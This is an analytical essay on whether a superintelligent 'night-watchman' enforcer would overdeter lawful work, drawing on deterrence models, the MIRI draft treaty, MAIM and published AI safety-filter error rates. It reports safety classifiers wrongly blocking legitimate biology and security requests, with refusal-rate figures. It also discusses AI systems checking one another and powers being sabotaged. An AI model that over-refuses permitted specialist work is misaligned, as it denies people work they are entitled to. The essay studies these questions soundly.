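AI companies already do some enforcement of their own with automated filters, which scan users' requests and the model's replies and block exchanges that seem to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The filters can't determine who is asking or why, so a vaccine researcher's questions may look much like those of someone planning an attack.

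Anthropic has published error rates for its safety filters. Its first prototype blocked too many harmless questions to be practical. In early 2025 it reported that an improved version refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations. That May it began using such filters with its Claude Opus 4 model, aimed narrowly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In September it said it had cut false positives tenfold since first describing the method, and in January 2026 it reported that a newer design refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

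These rates are averages over everyone, including people who ask for recipes or help with spreadsheets. If one conversation in a hundred is about biology and all the refusals fall there, an overall rate of 0.05% means the filter blocks 5% of biology conversations. If one in a thousand concerns dangerous microbes and all the refusals fall there, it blocks half of those. Both figures are illustrations, and they overstate the mistakes because some refusals are correct. Kaplow's point about concentrated errors applies here, since a filter that most people rarely notice can still seriously obstruct the few specialists whose work most resembles what it is meant to stop.

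AI developers have an interest in reporting low error rates, while most complaints about chilling are biased the other way. The developers' admissions of error are therefore more credible than the average rates they report. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that its filters sometimes caught normal content, and it let affected users continue the conversation with a less capable model. OpenAI warned in February 2026 that its systems might mistake legitimate security work for an attack and send the request to an older model. It also let security professionals regain access by verifying their identity. These statements confirm that the filters interrupt legitimate work, but they don't show how often researchers gave up projects as a result.

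In the railway model, a mild response of this kind should cause little retreat. A researcher whose question is blocked loses some time but can turn to an older AI model or a colleague, and so has little reason to avoid nearby questions that the filter would allow. Suspending the researcher's account would be a much larger penalty jump, especially for someone who uses the AI model every day, and could make people avoid the whole subject. Identity checks reduce the errors for those who pass them, which helps a university laboratory more than an independent researcher, who may have no institution to vouch for the work.

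## Which causes of overdeterrence would a superintelligent enforcer remove?

Unlike courts, the filters on AI models already check every request, block instead of fining, and act immediately. A superintelligent enforcer could go further on all three, and it might also make fewer mistakes and give clearer rules. Most of these changes would make people less afraid of doing what the law permits, but better detection could make them more afraid. No such enforcer exists, so we can only deduce the effects from models of deterrence, by changing one feature of enforcement at a time. The numbers below are illustrations.

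### Catching every violation

Suppose that the enforcer notices a violation with probability d. The railway then pays for the harm only if it has broken the law and the enforcer notices. At the best level of risk, one more unit changes its expected profit by

[1 − dF(x∗)]L′(x∗) − d f(x∗)L(x∗)

When d is 1, this is the formula for full damages. As d rises, the escape term shrinks because the railway is less likely to get away with the extra harm, and the jump term grows because crossing the line is more likely to cost it the whole of L(x∗). Both changes make the railway more cautious.

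Calfee and Craswell derive an expression of the same form for laws under which an injurer pays nothing if the victim was careless too. The railway cannot change its chance of escaping liability this way by running its trains differently, so that chance can only give it a reason to take less care. Poor detection has the same effect, as long as the railway's own caution does not change the chance that someone notices a violation.

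The table shows the railway's choice under full damages. The best level is still 5.

| Share of violations detected | Clear line at 5 | Line between 4 and 6 | Line between 1 and 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 5.16 | 6.47 |
| 75% | 5 | 4.68 | 5.81 |
| 100% | 5 | 4.38 | 5.33 |

Better detection does no harm when the line is clear, and it helps when the line could be almost anywhere, because it restrains a railway that was taking far too much risk. But it can cause overcompliance when the law is moderately vague, and Raskolnikov doubts that real laws are often much vaguer than that. If the line is somewhere between 4 and 6, poor detection counteracts the railway's fear of misjudging the line, and the two effects cancel out when the enforcer catches about 57% of violations. Above that rate, the railway overcomplies, and it does so more as detection improves.

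Society loses little in this example, because the activity is still worth 24.6 out of a possible 25. Larger penalties do more damage, but changes in detection then have less effect. Under the fixed penalty of 100, the railway stays at 4 once the enforcer detects more than about 18% of violations.

Universal detection could also change the behavior of a firm that had not responded to vague law. Baker and Raskolnikov's feedlot, whose regulator pursued large violations more often than small ones, captured 60% of its waste both when the law might require 30% or 70% and when it might require 10% or 90%. Now suppose an enforcer catches every shortfall, however small, and still charges $1 million. At 60%, the feedlot expects to pay $500,000 under either version of the law. It can avoid this only by capturing 70% in the first case and 90% in the second, and it will do so unless the extra work is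 very expensive. In Baker and Raskolnikov's model, targeted enforcement makes uncertainty costly to firms, but it also greatly reduces the expected penalty for falling slightly short.

An enforcer that catches more violations should therefore punish each one less. Suppose it can set the penalty for the slightest violation separately, and the line lies between 4 and 6. The right penalty is 15 if the enforcer detects half of all violations, but 5 if it detects them all. Doubling detection cuts the right penalty by two thirds rather than half because the railway is also much less likely to escape paying for extra harm.

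Another option is to leave detection imperfect. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) argues that automated systems should keep some inefficiency and indeterminacy, partly as a safeguard against perfect enforcement. The railway model gives a separate reason to leave detection imperfect. But this option is hard to apply to catastrophes, because an enforcer that let 43% of attempted pandemics go ahead would fail at its only purpose.

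Forethought suggests matching surveillance to the stakes, tolerating a few colonists who avoid their taxes but keeping extremely robust monitoring for anything that might destroy the universe. On the railway model, the clarity of each rule also matters, because intense surveillance does the least damage where everyone knows exactly what the rule forbids.

### Making fewer mistakes

Greater accuracy should reduce the chill. In the earlier example of Kaplow's model, the authorities examined half of all harmless acts and a court wrongly imposed a $400 sanction on 10% of those, so the expected sanction was $20 and people gave up a fifth of their harmless acts. If an enforcer examined every act but wrongly sanctioned one harmless act in a thousand, the expected sanction would fall to 40 cents, and people would give up 0.4% of their harmless acts.

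Heavier sanctions could cancel the improvement. If the sanction rose to $20,000, the expected sanction would be $20 again. An enforcer confident in its accuracy might see little harm in sanctions that large, because it would expect almost everyone it punished to be guilty.

The improvement also depends on whether people believe in it. If they know that the enforcer examines everything but still think it is wrong 10% of the time, they perceive an expected sanction of $40. The chill is then twice as large as before, even though the enforcer is now a hundred times more accurate.

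People might be slow to learn the true error rate. If the enforcer had examined 30 harmless projects close to the line without a mistake, people could rule out only error rates above about 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out an error rate above one in a thousand would take about 3,000 such cases without a mistake, and few people do anything that looks like the early stages of a catastrophe.

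Prevention makes the enforcement record even harder to interpret. A court that wrongly convicts someone of murder may have to admit it when the supposed victim turns up alive. If an enforcer stops an experiment it considers dangerous, nobody finds out whether the experiment would have caused a disaster. Even if outsiders can count the interventions, they may have no way to tell how many were mistakes.

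Having a second system check the first might reduce mistaken enforcement. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes a variation with a division of powers, in which one AI system decides what to do, another verifies that the decision is within the mandate, and a third carries it out. If two systems each misjudge 10% of harmless projects, their mistakes are unrelated, and the enforcer acts only when both agree, it will stop 1% of harmless projects by mistake. But if both systems learned from the same material, they may misjudge the same projects, and the second check would add little.

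*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) illustrates the problem with present-day AI models. Three models and three people graded legal reasoning about European Court of Human Rights cases. When they graded how comprehensive the reasoning was, agreement was 0.41 among the models and only 0.09 among the people, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Each model's grades were only weakly correlated with the people's consensus. The models' agreement with one another is therefore poor evidence that they were right, though they may not have been wrong, since the people agreed so little that there was hardly a consensus to match.

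Some of Neyman's readers doubt that states would trust any AI judge. One points out that powerful states have rarely deferred to impartial human judges, even though suitable people existed, and thinks it is not obvious that even a perfectly aligned AI would be more impartial. Another expects a well-behaved AI to have many values besides those its job requires, and thinks governments would therefore not rely on its neutrality.

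A partial improvement in accuracy can make overdeterrence worse. As with Kuvalekar and colleagues' doctors, better verifiable evidence can make well-meaning people more afraid to act on judgement they cannot prove. Nearly perfect evidence would not have this effect.

### Blocking instead of punishing

An enforcer that prevents harm has less need to punish anyone. If Neyman's night watchman saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would first tell Russia that the invasion could not succeed, and destroy Russia's weapons only if the warning failed. Neyman thinks the rational response would be to back off.

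Suppose an enforcer takes the gentlest approach and stops the railway at the line without penalizing it. The penalty jump is then zero, so the railway has no reason to stop short of the line. It can plan to run as many trains as it likes and leave the enforcer to stop it. The fire risk will be exactly what the enforcer permits, so a badly placed line still does damage directly, even though the railway doesn't cut trains for fear of crossing it.

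Most projects are not like this, because people have to spend money before they find out whether the enforcer will object. Suppose that a harmless project costs 60 and returns 100, all at the end. If a block would come only after the developer has spent the full 60, the expected profit is

(1 − p) × 100 − 60

where p is the feared chance of a block. This is positive only if p is below 40%. If the block would come after the developer has spent just 5, the expected profit is

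(1 − p) × 40 − p × 5

and the developer goes ahead unless p is above about 89%. In general, if the developer would gain G from finishing the project and lose S from a block, it drops the project when p is greater than G/(G + S). Here G is 40.

| When the block comes | Loss from a block | Developer drops the project if the feared chance of a block exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Before any spending | 0 | Never |
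| After spending 5 | 5 | 89% |
| After spending 20 | 20 | 67% |
| After spending 60 | 60 | 40% |
| After spending 60, and the enforcer also destroys equipment worth 100 | 160 | 20% |

The last row applies to Neyman's night watchman if it ever uses force. Nobody would be hurt, but losing its weapons would be a heavy penalty for an army. An army that expected no warning might avoid lawful exercises near a border, in case the night watchman mistook them for an invasion. With a reliable warning, the army could turn back and keep its weapons, so it would risk only the cost of the exercise. The warning therefore does more to prevent overdeterrence than the promise not to injure anyone.

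Laboratories may not be able to count on a warning before the enforcer acts. An invasion takes weeks to prepare and is hard to conceal, so the enforcer would lose nothing by warning the invader. But someone making a biological weapon could use a warning to hide the evidence or finish sooner. The enforcer might therefore act without notice against anything that looked like such a weapon, including legitimate research it had misjudged.

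AI developers would probably be better placed. Neyman would let the night watchman audit a rival ASI instead of forbidding it, perhaps by overseeing much of its training. A developer under continuous audit would hear about objections before it had spent most of the money. It would still lose whatever it had already spent, and it would have to pay for the chips and electricity for a large training run in advance.

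Earlier decisions rest on less evidence, so they are likely to include more mistakes, but the developer may still prefer them. Suppose that a project would earn the developer a profit of 40 if allowed. If it faces a 30% chance of a mistaken block after spending 60, its expected profit is 10. If it faces a 60% chance after spending only 5, its expected profit is 13. Other people may prefer the later decision. If the project is a vaccine worth far more to patients than to the developer, patients would rather have a 70% chance of getting it than a 40% chance.

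The enforcer could also reimburse developers for what they had spent on a blocked project. This would remove the loss from a block, and so the fear of one. But developers would then have nothing to lose by starting projects that the enforcer was almost certain to stop.

### Turning standards into instructions

A clear line reduces overdeterrence more than any of these other changes. A railway that knows the line is at 5 chooses 5 under all three earlier penalty rules, even when the enforcer catches every violation.

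Casey and Niblett's *The Death of Rules and Standards* predicts that machines will be able to provide this clarity for laws that now depend on vague standards. Lawmakers would set a goal, and a machine would translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands covering all possible situations. Someone facing a legal choice would receive only the command that applied, which they call a micro-directive.

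*A Framework for the New Personalization of Law*, a 2019 essay, explains the idea with road signs. A yield sign is a standard, because drivers have to judge for themselves whether it is safe to go. A stop sign is clear but crude, since it makes everyone stop even when the road is empty. A smart traffic light accounts for traffic and weather, using calculations no driver could follow, and then shows the driver red or green.

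An enforcer could do the same for virus research. Under the 2014 pause on gain-of-function funding, scientists had to guess which results they might "reasonably" anticipate. Under a micro-directive, a laboratory would learn whether it was allowed to run a particular experiment on a particular strain. It could ask before it spent anything, which would put the laboratory in the top row of the table.

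Endicott and Yeung (2021), in *The Death of Law?*, agree that such a system could let people know their legal position with unprecedented clarity, for example through a "legal satnav" that sends instructions to their phones. They also accept that a machine might assess whether a particular driver is impaired, which would be more precise than one alcohol limit for everyone. But they regard a society run mainly by personal commands as managed, not governed by law. General rules let people work out how to comply and require officials to give reasons for what they do, while a command calculated from a mass of data may do neither.

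This objection concerns freedom and responsible government, but it also bears on overdeterrence. A laboratory can plan ten years of research around a rule if it understands the reason for it. If the enforcer tells it only whether tomorrow's experiment is allowed, it must still guess what equipment and staff it will need later. To remove that doubt, the enforcer would have to explain its decisions or answer hypothetical questions about future projects.

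Instructions might also frighten people. *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement* (Penney and Schneier, 2023) describes a future in which people receive personal legal instructions all day from a system so complex that nobody can explain its reasoning. It cites studies, some of them Penney's own, in which personalized legal threats or commands from an authority made people less willing to speak or act freely. An enforcer concerned only with catastrophes would have no reason to instruct most people. The few it did instruct would be hearing from a power they could not resist, and a laboratory told to stop one experiment might cancel several others that the enforcer would have allowed.

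In *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, Guenther examines the hopes that AI could supply a single correct answer for every legal case and that it would end lawbreaking. In the railway model, an enforcer that achieved near-perfect compliance without supplying clear answers would produce the widest retreat.

### Who would interpret the mandate?

Neyman expects governments to disagree about what the night watchman's rules mean. They could settle the foreseeable disputes before building the night watchman. For example, China might insist on an exception for Taiwan, which Neyman would find sad but perhaps necessary. For later disputes, Neyman suggests a panel of humans, AIs, or humans with AI assistants that would act as a court.

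The night watchman might also work out the answers itself. Neyman says it could be instructed either to simulate a particular panel of people and see what they would agree on, or to find a fair bargain between the world powers in proportion to their power.

These procedures would leave actors with different amounts of doubt. A human panel would take time, and people might wait until it ruled, as medical device firms did during litigation. A simulated panel could immediately answer any number of hypothetical questions. It would give two companies the same reply to the same question, whereas two lawyers might give them different odds. The bargain between powers would be harder to predict, because its outcome would change with the balance of power. A small country would also expect most ambiguities to be resolved against it, so it would have reason to keep a wider safety margin than a large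 one.

Early experiments suggest that AI judges may be easier to predict than human ones, at least where earlier cases exist. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. This makes the model a formalist, a judge who follows legal rules strictly, rather than a realist, who is influenced by fairness or sympathy (terms used in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*). Firms can plan more easily when the judge is a formalist. But an enforcer with a new mandate against catastrophes would have few precedents to follow, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its decisions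 are weak evidence of how a superintelligence would judge.

Governments might reject a simulated panel even if they could predict its rulings. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that turning words on a page into a legitimate act of legal interpretation takes "something more", and that supporters of AI interpretation have no plausible account of what that is. A government that fully understood a ruling would know where the line was, even if it considered the ruling illegitimate. But if many governments held that view, they would press for changes, and people making long-term plans would have to allow for that.

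### Why the line could stay unclear

A more intelligent enforcer would not settle disputes about what its mandate is for. Casey and Niblett stress that a machine can turn a goal into instructions only if lawmakers supply the goal and state it precisely. If they told a machine to set speed limits that minimised accidents, it would set them all at zero. Lawmakers would have to say exactly how much weight to give to fast travel, safety, pollution and fuel. By the same reasoning, an enforcer told only to minimise the risk of a pandemic would close every laboratory that handles viruses. To let useful research continue, its designers would have to decide how much risk a new vaccine is worth, and people disagree about that.

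Casey and Niblett expect such disagreements to be the biggest obstacle to their scheme. They contrast sentencing with bail, where the goal is fairly clear because judges have to balance the burden of detention against the risk that a defendant will flee or commit another crime. A study they cite found that an algorithm assessed those risks more accurately than judges did. In sentencing, some people want to deter crime and others want retribution, and a machine would need different information for each goal.

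One of Neyman's readers asks what the night watchman should do if China sends police officers to Taiwan to arrest people. This is ordinary policing if Taiwan is part of China, but it may be the start of an invasion if Taiwan is a separate country. The night watchman could have every fact about the operation and still have no answer, unless the governments that built it had agreed on one. The reader doubts that simple rules without loopholes can describe international politics.

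Casey and Niblett describe a machine that needs no stated goal because it predicts, from past cases, what judges would have decided. This works best for heavily litigated questions, such as whether a worker is an employee or a contractor. It is unsuitable for rarely litigated areas, which would hopefully include attempted catastrophes. If the predictions replaced judges, there would also be few or no new cases, so the law would stop developing. Even with plenty of data, lawmakers would still have to settle some questions, such as what the machine should tell a person whom it predicts 60% of judges would find liable.

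Undiscovered dangers are a separate source of doubt. If someone finds a new way to destroy the universe, Forethought wants every nightwatchman to learn of it and watch for it. The same physics research could then be permitted one day and forbidden the next. More tailored instructions would not solve this problem. An enforcer could exempt slow probes from Forethought's rule one by one only if it knew which probes were harmless, and Forethought made the rule broad because nobody knows that yet. A superintelligence would presumably discover many dangers sooner than humans would, but while it was still looking, it could not promise that an unexplored line of research would stay legal.

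An enforcer might also know exactly where the line is and refuse to say. Casey and Niblett note that taxpayers who know the precise content of a law can arrange their affairs to evade its spirit. They suggest that in areas where evasion is a greater concern than uncertainty, a government could fix the law in advance but reveal it only after people have acted. Preventing bioterrorism looks like such an area, since terrorists could use a list of forbidden experiments as a guide. If the enforcer kept the list secret, vaccine researchers would have to guess what was on it. The enforcer could reduce this guesswork by privately answering questions from laboratories it trusted, much as AI companies give verified security professionals wider access.

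Finally, the rules might change. Forethought would have the nightwatchmen adopt a new prohibition if everyone voted for it. Neyman would make the rules difficult to amend, with changes requiring a consensus of the world's major powers. People can plan more easily around rules that are hard to change, but Forethought warns that a code that is too broad and too hard to update could prevent moral and social progress.

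Even a small chance that the rules will be amended can deter a long project. Suppose the developer who spends 60 to earn 100 gets the money only after ten years. Today's rules clearly permit the project, and the enforcer never makes a mistake. But if each year brings a 5% chance of an amendment forbidding the project, the chance of a ban within ten years is just over 40%. Expected earnings fall just below 60, so the developer drops the project. Governments could remove this fear by promising to apply new prohibitions only to new projects, but they could hardly keep that promise if an existing project turned out to threaten everyone.

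## What might governments, firms and labs give up under such an enforcer?

Each duty in the published proposals is close to some activity that the enforcer would permit. Whether people would give up that activity depends on how unclear the boundary is, how much a mistaken block would harm them and how much they would gain by going ahead. The predictions in this section are based on the wording of the proposals, the models and the closest existing cases.

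### Where the duties become unclear

In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, the night watchman steps in when it detects Russia preparing to invade Poland. An army moves troops, fuel and field hospitals forward before an invasion, and does much the same before a large exercise. The difference lies in what the commanders intend, which may change once the troops are in place.

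Civil conflict is harder still. The reader who asked about Chinese police in Taiwan also asked who may intervene if a state starts killing a regional ethnic group and the group tries to secede. The night watchman must prevent both genocide and invasion, but a neighbour that sent troops to protect the group would be invading. The night watchman could avoid this problem by itself stopping the killing. But in a civil war short of genocide, neither the government nor its neighbours would know what they were allowed to do.

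The night watchman's vaguest duty may be to prevent "underhanded negotiation tactics". Neyman's example is the United States threatening to draw pictures of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal. One reader replied that most negotiating tactics are underhanded in some sense, because they use leverage over the other side. Threats to impose a tariff or withhold a vote also use leverage. Another reader warned that a superintelligence under American or Chinese control could try to disrupt the other country's culture with propaganda, a danger the proposal does not list. The reader thought the night watchman could prevent this but would have to separate legitimate from illegitimate influence. Foreign broadcasters and aid programmes would then be operating near that boundary.

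These examples weaken the idea that a narrow mandate doesn't affect ordinary life. Little in the uncertain zone around a ban on releasing deadly viruses is worth doing anyway, but a ban on underhanded bargaining is different, because governments bargain every day and some of that bargaining falls in the uncertain zone.

In space, it is unclear when a mission becomes a claim. Neyman imagines England signing a treaty in 1700 that traded parts of Canada for the Milky Way beyond Earth. The signatories could not have known what they were giving away, and they did not speak for people born later. The night watchman would therefore stop a country from sending probes to colonise a region it had claimed too early, but Neyman does not explain in detail how parts of space would become available. A telescope sent to another star would presumably be allowed, but a probe that builds a factory there might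 not be. Forethought would delay launches until people had settled the night watchman's design and rules, and perhaps until technology was almost fully developed.

AI developers would have to judge when a training run might produce a rival ASI. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, explains why this is difficult. Developers have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and a model's abilities can grow considerably after its main training. A company therefore can't promise in advance what a run will produce. But Neyman wants the night watchman to keep improving itself so that it can safely permit more capable AI. A project that looks doubtful now may then be plainly allowed a few years later.

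### Governments

Governments might well give up military exercises near a border, at least if commanders doubt that the night watchman would warn them before using force. The minister who approved the exercise would probably take the blame for any intervention, and even a mistaken warning would embarrass the government by implying that it was planning an invasion.

Some cuts in military activity would not be overdeterrence, however. A country that no longer fears invasion needs fewer exercises and may cancel them to save money. It would be overdeterrence if the country cancelled exercises it still wanted because it feared the night watchman would mistakenly block them. It may still want exercises because its army helps after earthquakes, for example, and would be its main defence if the major powers retired the night watchman, which Neyman would let them do by consensus.

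A rival gains little when another country cancels military exercises, as long as the enforcer prevents invasions. In space, however, if one government postpones a lawful mining mission because it might look like a territorial claim, another can take the site. That competition should keep the major powers operating close to the limit of what the enforcer allows.

In a secession dispute, a central government might hold back from lawful policing in the rebellious region for fear that the night watchman would mistake it for the start of a massacre. Separatists might also take more risks if they expected protection. It is hard to say which effect would be larger, because no existing enforcer guarantees separatists this kind of protection.

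Hard bargaining might become more important under a night watchman. One of Neyman's readers observed that war is the last resort in today's geopolitics, and that banning it makes the next-best fallback matter a great deal. States that could no longer threaten force would presumably rely more on economic and political pressure, where the duty about underhanded tactics is vague. Governments would face that duty more often as the night watchman got better at keeping the peace.

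Governments would negotiate the enforcer's mandate, which gives them a protection that firms and laboratories lack. Another reader doubted that any major nation would give up either invasion as a last resort or underhanded tactics. If so, the major powers would probably remove or narrow the enforcer's duties to prevent these before they signed. Small countries would have less say and would find a mistake harder to bear, like the developing countries that still avoided strict tobacco rules after Uruguay won its case.

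### Firms

The nightwatchman proposals contain little about companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty written at MIRI, covers them in more detail. The treaty relies on human inspectors and a coalition led by the United States and China, so its enforcer would be weaker than a nightwatchman but have a similar aim.

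Under the draft, a factory must stop making AI chips if inspectors cannot track its output, and an operator must power off installed chips if inspectors cannot verify what the chips are doing. Both rules apply even if the company has done nothing wrong. Calfee and Craswell's railway could lower its chance of liability by taking more care, but a chip maker has little control over whether inspectors' methods keep up with new technology, so its surest protection is not to build the factory.

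The rules could also change during the life of an investment. Scher and colleagues mention that the treaty might later restrict research into consumer hardware that can train AI efficiently. A company that designs processors for game consoles would then have to guess whether its next product might be good enough at training AI to fall under the restriction. But the draft presumes approval for chip sales between member countries and lets large data centres stay in place under private ownership. Those provisions should reassure firms that already have chips more than firms deciding whether to build new factories.

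Suppliers would probably retreat further than the firms they supply. The previous section's threshold for dropping a project, G/(G + S), shows why. Suppose a biotechnology company would gain 40 from a vaccine and lose 60 if the enforcer blocked it. The company goes ahead unless it puts the chance of a block above 40%. Now suppose its equipment supplier would earn 1 from the sale, but fears losing 50 if the enforcer shut down its plant for helping. The supplier refuses at any chance above about 2%. Both may have the same opinion of the vaccine's safety, yet the company loses its equipment. (These numbers are illustrations.)

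Insurers would have a similar problem. If the true chance of a mistaken block is 1%, the vaccine company's expected loss is 0.6. But an insurer with no record of past blocks might assume 20% and charge at least 12, almost a third of the company's profit. The insurer could also refuse to cover enforcement, and a lender that requires insurance would then refuse the loan.

Inside these firms, a manager who approved a customer would be blamed if the enforcer intervened, but few people would notice if the manager turned the customer away. Competitors willing to serve that customer can limit the damage, but in advanced chips they often can't. Scher and colleagues report that the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90% of the market for making the most advanced processors, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. If either company refused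 permitted business out of caution, the customer would have almost no other supplier.

### Laboratories

The MIRI draft would ban AI training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². It would also ban keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities. A group with 16 chips would need about a week to reach the lower training limit and two years to reach the upper one. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, so the rule itself includes a safety margin, as Forethought's rule for probes does. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models released in 2025, each took at least four times as much computation as the ban would allow.

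The limits on research would cause more doubt. The draft restricts work that would "materially advance toward ASI" or make the treaty harder to verify, and encourages work on particular applications such as medical diagnosis. But a team trying to train its diagnostic model on fewer scans may discover a method that makes every kind of model cheaper to train, and it can't know this until it has the method. The draft also forbids anyone to fund, teach or publish banned research, so a university might worry about a lecture course as well as an experiment.

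Researchers could face serious consequences. Scher and colleagues say penalties may need to be severe, and in a footnote they suggest that governments could consider treating a deliberate attempt to build ASI as a crime against humanity. Inspectors could interview people who work in neighbouring fields, track their employment and place auditors in projects that are hard to distinguish from banned ones. The railway model predicts that people will stay well away from the boundary of what is banned when a vague test carries such a severe penalty. Scher and colleagues hope the damage outside AI will be negligible, but accept that restrictions within AI may have to be fairly broad.

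The draft requires an international body to answer researchers' questions about where the boundary lies. A university group that got a quick, binding answer would have little reason to avoid permitted work. But the body could also redraw the boundary, so an answer might stop applying before the project ends.

A promising research result could itself lead to a ban. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario that recommends how the United States and China could delay superintelligence until 2040, with AI research open to public view. A critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, quotes an episode from the scenario set in 2031. In it, a Chinese company gets encouraging results in continual learning, which would let an AI system pick up new skills while in use. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators fear that continual learning would make pre-release safety tests worthless.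 The two presidents threaten and yell at each other, and China agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

The critic objects that the plan leaves such cases to bargaining between powers and has no procedure for deciding them. One of the scenario's creators replied that even this loose arrangement would be much better than the present situation, and invited proposals for a better one. The arrangement may be much better for reducing the risk of catastrophe, but it does not help a company choose its research. The Chinese company could not have known from the rules in 2030 that its project would end in a ban. Other companies would learn that the most valuable results attract the most attention, and some might choose safer and less useful topics.

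Leading AI companies would still have strong reasons to continue permitted work, because the possible profits are huge and a rival could take up whatever they dropped. An academic researcher has less to gain and could lose a career, so universities are likely to give up more permitted work than companies.

In pathogen research, the permitted work closest to what is prohibited includes vaccine tests, flu surveillance and the adaptation of viruses to mice. As under the 2014 pause, scientists would have to judge whether an experiment was allowed before they knew its result. If the enforcer blocked it, they could lose samples, staff and years of work. University administrators might be more cautious than the scientists, because they would share the blame but get little of the credit for a discovery. Other laboratories could take up an abandoned project, but they would face the same uncertainty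 about what was allowed, and there may be no other laboratory willing to work on a vaccine for a rare disease.

Laboratories might also fear that inspectors would find things they weren't looking for. One of Neyman's readers suggested AI inspectors that search only for self-replicating weapons and then lose their memory of everything except their official report. A laboratory could then admit them without exposing trade secrets or minor breaches of other rules. Another reader answered that people would not trust such a promise by default, and that governments would be tempted to use the searches for other purposes.

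### Why some actors might go right up to the line

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence scheme in which states threaten to sabotage any rival project that looks like a bid for dominance through AI. A familiar objection is that this threat gives states little reason to hold back, because a state that halts its own programme loses essentially what sabotage would take from it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes this objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research institute.

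A state would lose slightly more by continuing, because it would waste whatever it spent before the sabotage. Suppose that finishing a project costs another 50 and success is worth 1,000. The state continues unless it thinks the chance of being stopped is above 95%, whereas the equipment supplier, under the same formula, withdrew at 2%. An enforcer that never missed a clear violation would still deter the state from committing one. But if the line was vague, the state would continue even if it saw only a 6% chance that the project was permitted.

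Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage would still force the state to spend heavily on protecting its project, and that threats aimed at the riskiest methods would steer it towards safer ones. They also argue that a vague line can deter states. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested that threshold by taking down the US power grid. This example fits the railway model because the penalty is enormous, but it is weak evidence, since rivals may not have wanted to attack the grid anyway.

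Historical territorial disputes provide better evidence of probing. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, collected data on every case since 1918 in which a state simply seized territory. Two thirds of these seizures targeted a grey area, such as an ambiguous border or an island between two countries. Altman concludes that grey areas let states make gains without provoking a war. These seizures show that some governments treat an unclear line as an opportunity, but the two-thirds figure doesn't include the times states left a grey area alone, so we can't use it to judge whether probing is more common than restraint.

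They may also advance in steps too small to justify a response, a tactic known as salami slicing. MIRI expects this with AI research, where each new model speeds up the work a little and no single step obviously crosses the line. A superintelligent enforcer could add up the steps, but it would still need a rule for how many to allow.

If an actor probes the boundary and the enforcer blocks its project gently and explains why, other actors learn where the boundary is without having their own projects blocked. Each of them would therefore prefer someone else to go first. Major powers might do most of the probing while small states and laboratories waited for the results.

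Actors might also relax their own precautions because they expect the enforcer to catch any serious mistake. A virus laboratory could spend less on training and protective equipment if it believed that nothing it did could start a pandemic. But those precautions also prevent smaller accidents, such as an infection that kills three technicians, which the enforcer would leave to national governments. Laboratories could then take too little care in their work even while being overly cautious about which experiments they run.

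The table gives the most likely direction for each kind of actor. The confidence ratings are judgements, and they are lower where the closest evidence comes from a very different enforcer.

| Actor | Likely retreat | Main cause | Nearest present evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major powers | Little, with some probing | Large gains and influence over the mandate | Altman's data on seized territory | Moderate |
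| Small states | Some border exercises and hard bargaining | Little influence over the rules, and mistakes they can't afford | Delayed tobacco laws in poorer countries | Low to moderate |
| Suppliers, insurers and lenders | Many permitted customers | Small gain from each customer, large feared loss | Implant materials and correspondent banking | Fairly high |
| AI laboratories | Little at leading companies, more in universities | Vague research limits, set against very large rewards for companies | Product delays in Europe, which had several causes | Low |
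| Pathogen laboratories | Useful work that resembles weapons research | Results unknown in advance, and institutions that bear the penalty | US research pauses of 2014 and 2025 | Moderate |

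## When is a wide safety margin worth its cost?

Giving up permitted work is a loss, but it can be justified. If a hundred laboratories drop an experiment that would have led one of them to release a virus that killed everyone, few people would regret losing the other ninety-nine experiments. In Kaplow's model, more chilling is likewise acceptable as the possible harm grows.

Let r be the amount by which people's caution lowers the chance of a catastrophe, H the harm the catastrophe would do, and C the total value of the permitted acts that people give up. The caution is worthwhile when

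r × H > C

Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), an essay on how to weigh survival against the quality of the future, gives a rough figure for H. The US government values reductions in risk at about $10 million per life saved. On that basis, Americans would pay more than $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone in the country. That figure is low for extinction because it leaves out the rest of the world and all future generations.

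If the harm would be $1 trillion, caution that lowered its probability by 0.1 percentage points would justify losing up to 100 projects worth $10 million each. A reduction of one in a million would justify losing only $1 million, a tenth of the value of one project.

It is easy to overestimate how much wide safety margins reduce risk, because the enforcer would stop most dangerous projects anyway. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone will attempt something that would kill everyone, and the enforcer stops 99% of such attempts. The remaining risk is 0.1%. If preventing everyone's death is valued at $1 quadrillion, wide margins that halved the chance of an attempt would be worth $500 billion. If the enforcer stopped all but one attempt in a million, the same margins would be worth only $50 million.

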